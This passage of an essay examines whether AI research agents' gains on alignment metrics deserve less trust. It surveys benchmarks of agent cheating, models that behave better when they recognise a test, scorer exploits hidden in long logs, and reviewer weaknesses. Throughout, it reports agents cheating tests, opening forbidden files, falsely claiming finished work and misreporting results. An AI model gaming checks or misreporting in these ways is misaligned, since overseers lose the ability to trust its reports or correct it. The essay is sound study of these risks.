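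| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Fooling the scorer, defeating the purpose or crossing a boundary | The newest Claude and Gemini models cheat less than slightly older ones |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the tests count. The gap in SpecBench includes ordinary bugs. A weak model may write each part of a database without cheating but fail to make the parts work together, so a smaller gap may reflect better engineering rather than less cheating. In ImpossibleBench, a bug is very unlikely to help an agent pass, but a more capable agent is better at making a cheat work. Some passes may also come from attempts to fix a broken test rather than to cheat, although the instructions forbade such fixes.

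*CheatBench* comes closest to measuring whether an agent chooses to cheat. It plants clues to forbidden help in ten kinds of work. In one task, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken from what it shows, but a note in the image file points to another file containing the coordinates. Finding the note isn't cheating, but opening that file is. Cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47%. The older models found fewer of the clues, but they also cheated less often after finding one, so ability doesn't fully explain their lower rates.

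The Gray Swan and CheatBench trends are compatible because they cover different periods. CheatBench compares models from 2025 with models from mid-2026, while Gray Swan mostly compares mid-2026 with the end of the year. Cheating may have risen as agents became more capable and then fallen as companies worked on it. Where the two overlap, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less often than Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash in both. But individual figures depend heavily on the set-up. When Phan and colleagues ran Muse Spark 1.3 with general agent software instead of its developer's own, its average cheating rate rose from 42% to 97%.

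A newer model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on an unfinished benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. On one task, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also misreported some of its solutions and exploited a flawed scorer on an ordinary programming task. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work, but they suggest that Fable 5.2's low cheating rates may not carry over to work that doesn't look like a test.

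The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic probably cheat less on short tasks than the models of mid-2026. It is less clear that they would also cheat less in research, because none of the four tests has agents spend days trying to raise a research metric, with a score after every attempt.

### What the substitutes cost

Rules that exclude degenerate solutions can also exclude good ones. A reviewer who approved only plausible ideas might have blocked the April study's unexpected successes. In preliminary experiments by Wen and colleagues, workflows prescribed by people often made agents less flexible and their results worse. Requiring a write-up with five references restricts agents less than a fixed workflow does, but it still favours methods that resemble earlier ones.

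Scoring rules can also reject useful methods. Method A in the jailbreak example scored zero, although it nearly solved two of the three problems and somebody could have combined it with a method for the third. The August study's ban on copying a stronger model's answers was reasonable because Chen and colleagues wanted the gains to come from the method itself, but a company that only wanted a safer model might welcome a method that broke the ban.

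Most repairs also cover only the exploits that somebody has thought of. Every exploit that Wen and colleagues found surprised them, even though they had tried to remove shortcuts from their data. Tests of agents have the same limit. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in programming tasks so that software can reliably detect their use without a human or a language model as judge. But a count of planted exploits leaves out any others that an agent uses. Phan and colleagues write that a low score on their benchmark means only that an agent "did not take the opportunities we planted".

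Broader measures, such as testing in a new domain or giving agents an honest way to give up, don't require anyone to predict the exploit, but somebody has to build the new test or answer the request for help. Wen and colleagues expect this kind of work to become the bottleneck in alignment research as agents take over proposing ideas and running experiments.

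## Does the same score mean less when an agent earned it?

Suppose a human team and an AI research agent each submit a training method that improves a model's score on the same sycophancy benchmark by ten points. There is an argument for trusting the agent's result less, and it has four premises:

1. Metrics for alignment gained their credibility while people did the searching.
2. People left many degenerate solutions untried.
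3. Agents try more of them.
4. Reviewers have practice at spotting human errors.

If all four hold, the agent's ten points are weaker evidence that the model has become less sycophantic.

How much weaker depends on three quantities. Among a searcher's attempts, let h be the number of honest gains of this size, x the number of exploits that reach the same score, and d the share of exploits that reviewers catch. If reviewers accept all the honest work, then

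share of accepted gains that are real = h / (h + x(1 − d)).

The table uses invented figures for 1,000 attempts by each searcher.

| Searcher | Honest gains (h) | Exploits (x) | Exploits caught (d) | Accepted gains that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 100 | 2 | 50% | 99% |
| Agent | 100 | 20 | 50% | 91% |
| Agent whose exploits are harder to spot | 100 | 20 | 25% | 87% |
| The same agent with more honest gains | 500 | 20 | 25% | 97% |

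The bottom row shows a gap in the argument. An agent that finds ten times as many exploits as people do may also find five times as many honest gains, in which case its accepted results are nearly as reliable as theirs. So the third premise has to be that agents find more exploits per honest gain than people do.

### Where the credibility came from

Researchers can come to trust a metric by comparing it directly with the goal, or by using it for a long time without unpleasant surprises. A long record of use is weaker evidence that the metric tracks the goal once a different kind of searcher takes over.

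Direct comparison is rarely possible for the most serious alignment failures. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from the UK's AISI, points out that nobody can safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead use stand-ins, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the advanced AI.

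One objection is that these metrics had little credibility to begin with. The performance gap recovered, the score in the April weak-to-strong study, dates from 2023, so people had used it for less than three years before agents began to optimise it. Benchmarks can also be badly flawed from the start. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) found at least one major flaw in each of ten widely used benchmarks for AI agents. But a human team's gain on a metric that has hardly been tested is weak evidence too, which narrows the difference between the human result and the agent's without removing it.

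### What people left untried

The second premise is hard to verify, because abandoned attempts leave few traces. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The public history contains only the ideas that worked, so we can't tell from it how many others people tried and dropped. Surveys also show that many researchers select which results they report.

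However, the argument requires only the weaker claim that people rarely submitted degenerate solutions with high scores. Such solutions can be detected because their scores collapse on new data. The Kaggle study and the work with new ImageNet test sets found little such collapse after years of competition. This evidence comes from prediction contests and image classifiers, so it supports the claim for alignment metrics only by analogy.

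### Whether agents try more exploits

Some evidence goes against the third premise. In preliminary experiments at Meta, Li and colleagues found that agents rarely hacked when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. The few hacks they saw were familiar, such as making up results or picking lucky random seeds. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic also cheat less on short tasks than earlier ones did.

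However, bans had little effect on o3 in METR's tests or on most agents in *BAITBENCH*. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but an open research problem can look much the same to an agent that has run out of ideas.

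The premise is therefore well supported for models up to mid-2026 when they can see how the scorer works, even though most of their exploits are familiar from human research. It is less certain for newer models that are given clear rules.

### Mistakes that no human would make

The fourth premise is about review. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that people have built safeguards around human errors. Hospital staff count instruments after an operation, and casinos rotate dealers because people get careless when they repeat a task for too long. People also tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, and often admit they are unsure. A language model can make a mistake on almost any subject and sound just as confident as when it is right. Schneier and Sanders concede that some odd model behaviour, such as sensitivity to how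 a question is worded, has human parallels.

Bowkis and colleagues call errors that don't resemble human ones "alien mistakes". Their example is a test of whether a model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The test works only if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. An agent might save the test in a file called scheming_test.py, a name the tested model can read. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to check. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognise a test from details that no human reviewer would notice.

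That example is hypothetical, but Li and colleagues report a similar real case. The evidence files in one of their benchmarks were supposed to be neutral, but the agent writing the benchmark added notes that gave away the answers. In one note, it wrote that a table did not include certain models "as requested". A language model acting as reviewer found the leak, so another model may spot an alien mistake more easily than a person would.

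### Mistakes that survive because reviewers miss them

Bowkis and colleagues have a separate worry, that training selects for errors that pass review. Developers train models partly on human approval, so a model learns to avoid the mistakes its judges notice but not the ones they miss. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them. These errors could be the same hidden assumptions and unfair comparisons that reviewers have always missed in human papers.

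The two kinds of error need different remedies, because practice helps reviewers more with alien errors than with selected ones. After one test leaks through its file name, reviewers can check file names routinely. But if developers train the next model on the better reviewers' verdicts, it learns to avoid the errors they now catch, and those that remain tend to be ones they still miss.

Selection alone does not make accepted work worse, however. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of obvious errors and 80% of subtle ones.

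| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on approval | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Training removes obvious errors | 10 | 50 | 41 |
| Training turns obvious errors into subtle ones | 10 | 90 | 73 |

If training removes only obvious errors, reviewers catch 32% of the remaining errors instead of 55%, but the work that gets past them still contains slightly fewer errors than before. Training does harm when it also creates new subtle errors.

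Some evidence suggests that the same score can mean less when an agent earned it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judged models' answers before and after the models were trained on human approval. The training didn't make the models better at their tasks, but it made their wrong answers more convincing. The judges' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. These were older models, and the tasks were much simpler than research.

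### How good reviewers were to begin with

The number of exploits matters more than the reviewers' lack of practice, because reviewers may have little skill to lose. According to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors inserted into a manuscript, and training them helped little. If reviewers catch 30% of exploits in human work, their catch rate can fall by at most 30 percentage points. For the agent in the first table, with 100 honest gains and 20 exploits, that fall would reduce the share of accepted gains that are real from 88% to 83%.

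A better defence of the fourth premise is that people never relied on review alone. Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* notes that we often have good evidence that a colleague is mostly trying to do good research. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI, so we have to rely more on reviewing the finished work.

AI reviewers could take over some of this. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. In each of the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This is worrying because agents sometimes leave failed runs or a change of dataset out of their reports. Litvak didn't measure how often the systems flagged errors that weren't there.

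How many errors an AI reviewer finds depends heavily on its set-up. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a structured version of Claude Code found 73% of the errors planted in machine learning papers, a free-form version found 34%, and two reviewers tuned for machine learning found less than 5%. Expert scientists quoted in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) praised AI reviewers for checking code. One wrote that this was the only thing they did better than the human reviewers, but it matters here because many exploits are in code.

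Adding AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests. The survey of agent swarms describes a panel of nine model judges that made the same errors so often that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. The usual formula for correlated votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives a correlation ρ of about 0.44 for this panel. AI reviewers can also be fooled on purpose. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which they accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers.

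### One command among hundreds

Reviewers who have an agent's complete log can look for the exploit itself. Li and colleagues built HackBench to test how well language models do this. They ran GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 as agents on 13 machine learning research tasks and collected 41 runs with natural exploits. These exploits were too few and too similar, so they added 128 runs with planted ones. GLM-5.2 planted each exploit by inserting its commands into a run and changing the later output to match. Two other models checked the result, and people settled the models' disagreements.

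One exploit was to force a classifier's predictions to match the known balance of labels in the test set. Another was to return dummy text during a speed test, which raised the system's measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second.

The 169 logs have a median length of more than a million characters and 264 commands, and the median number of exploiting commands is one. The model reading the log has to name the exact commands. Its precision P is the share of the commands it names that belong to the exploit, and its recall R is the share of the exploit's commands that it names. The score combines them:

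F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a log contains one exploiting command and the model flags two commands, including the right one, then precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%.

Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average F1 of about 65 out of 100. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 61, and the other six models scored 53 or less. GPT-5.6 Sol found nearly 69% of the exploiting commands in an average log, but only 55% of the commands it flagged were exploits.

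Log review can be easier in practice than these scores suggest, because a supervisor mostly needs to know whether a run is suspect and can investigate the details afterwards. The judge in *EvilGenie*, for example, did well on clear cases in short programming problems. But HackBench may also overstate how well the models review logs, since every log contains an exploit and the benchmark therefore doesn't penalize false alarms on honest runs. It has no human reviewers for comparison, though few people would read a million characters to find one line.

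### When use exposes a false gain

The argument is stronger for alignment research than for capabilities research, which tries to make models more capable or cheaper. People usually discover a false gain in capabilities when they use the method.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, training takes less than two minutes, so anyone with the hardware can repeat it. METR (2026) had several models search for faster training methods. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but this was only noise. When METR re-ran their final methods, the methods were no faster than the starting program. METR also judged that the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' contributions. Real gains spread beyond the contest. For example, the developers of large models such as Kimi K2 adopted Muon, the training procedure that first appeared there.

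A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that companies can ultimately check capabilities against revenue, whereas judgements of alignment depend on fallible people. The consequences of an error also differ. If a training run fails, Carlsmith writes, "you pick yourself up; you try again". A company that deploys a dangerous model because of a flawed safety case (the argument and evidence that the model is safe) may not get another chance.

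Combining many results can make a false gain more dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by agents, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Suppose each result is half as likely if the model is scheming, and that we put the chance of scheming at 20% before reading the papers. If the papers are independent, they reduce the odds of scheming by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance to about 0.02%. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming model would give the same results as an honest one. The odds then fall by a factor of only 1 / (0.9/1,024 + 0.1), or about 10, and the chance of scheming is about 2.5%. A reader who missed the shared assumption would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 100. Human researchers also share assumptions, but copies of one model share their training as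 well.

The contrast between alignment and capabilities research isn't absolute. Carlsmith argues that much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, with experiments that run at computer speed and often need less computing power than capabilities research. Some alignment methods also get tested in practice. Anthropic tried one of the April study's ideas on a production model and found no clear gain, and a company could learn from its users that a chatbot is still sycophantic. Meanwhile, some capabilities gains are expensive to check. METR notes that finding out whether a new training method works at full scale can take millions of dollars of computing.

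The argument is therefore strongest for failures that ordinary use would not reveal until the model had a chance to do serious harm. Scheming is the clearest case, because a scheming model would have a reason to behave well until then.

### Logs, re-runs and fresh data

Agents also have advantages that could make their results easier to trust than people's, such as a complete log of their work. Luo and colleagues tested how much such records help by asking a language model to pick out flawed AI-run projects. For each of four kinds of flaw, it judged 200 projects, half of them flawed. It was right 51.4% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time when also given the logs and code. The improvement was largest for leaks of test data, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. Even with the logs, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

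An agent can also repeat its whole search without remembering the first attempt, which no human researcher can do. A team that fixes a flaw in the metric can rerun the same agent and see whether the gain returns. Testing the agent's method on fresh data is no harder than testing a person's, and the agent can do much of the work. Agents can also find errors. One of the AI systems in the NanoGPT speedrun discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

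If someone runs all these checks, an agent's gain can be better evidence than a human gain that nobody has audited. Each check has limits, though. A repeated search may find the same exploit again, and fresh data of the same kind may have the same flaw. None of the checks can show that a metric for honesty predicts how a more capable model will behave when the stakes are high.

A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a LessWrong summary of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, expects readers to give AI-generated research less weight because they will know that some of it is bad but not which parts. A million papers by agents might change their minds only as much as thousands of human papers would. On this view, the main problem is slower progress, and false confidence is a smaller one.

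To discount results correctly, though, readers need to know roughly how many are false, which they could learn from random audits. If auditors thoroughly examine 50 randomly chosen results and find no exploits, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of all results contain one. This limit applies only to exploits the auditors would recognise, so errors that training has selected to pass review could still be common.
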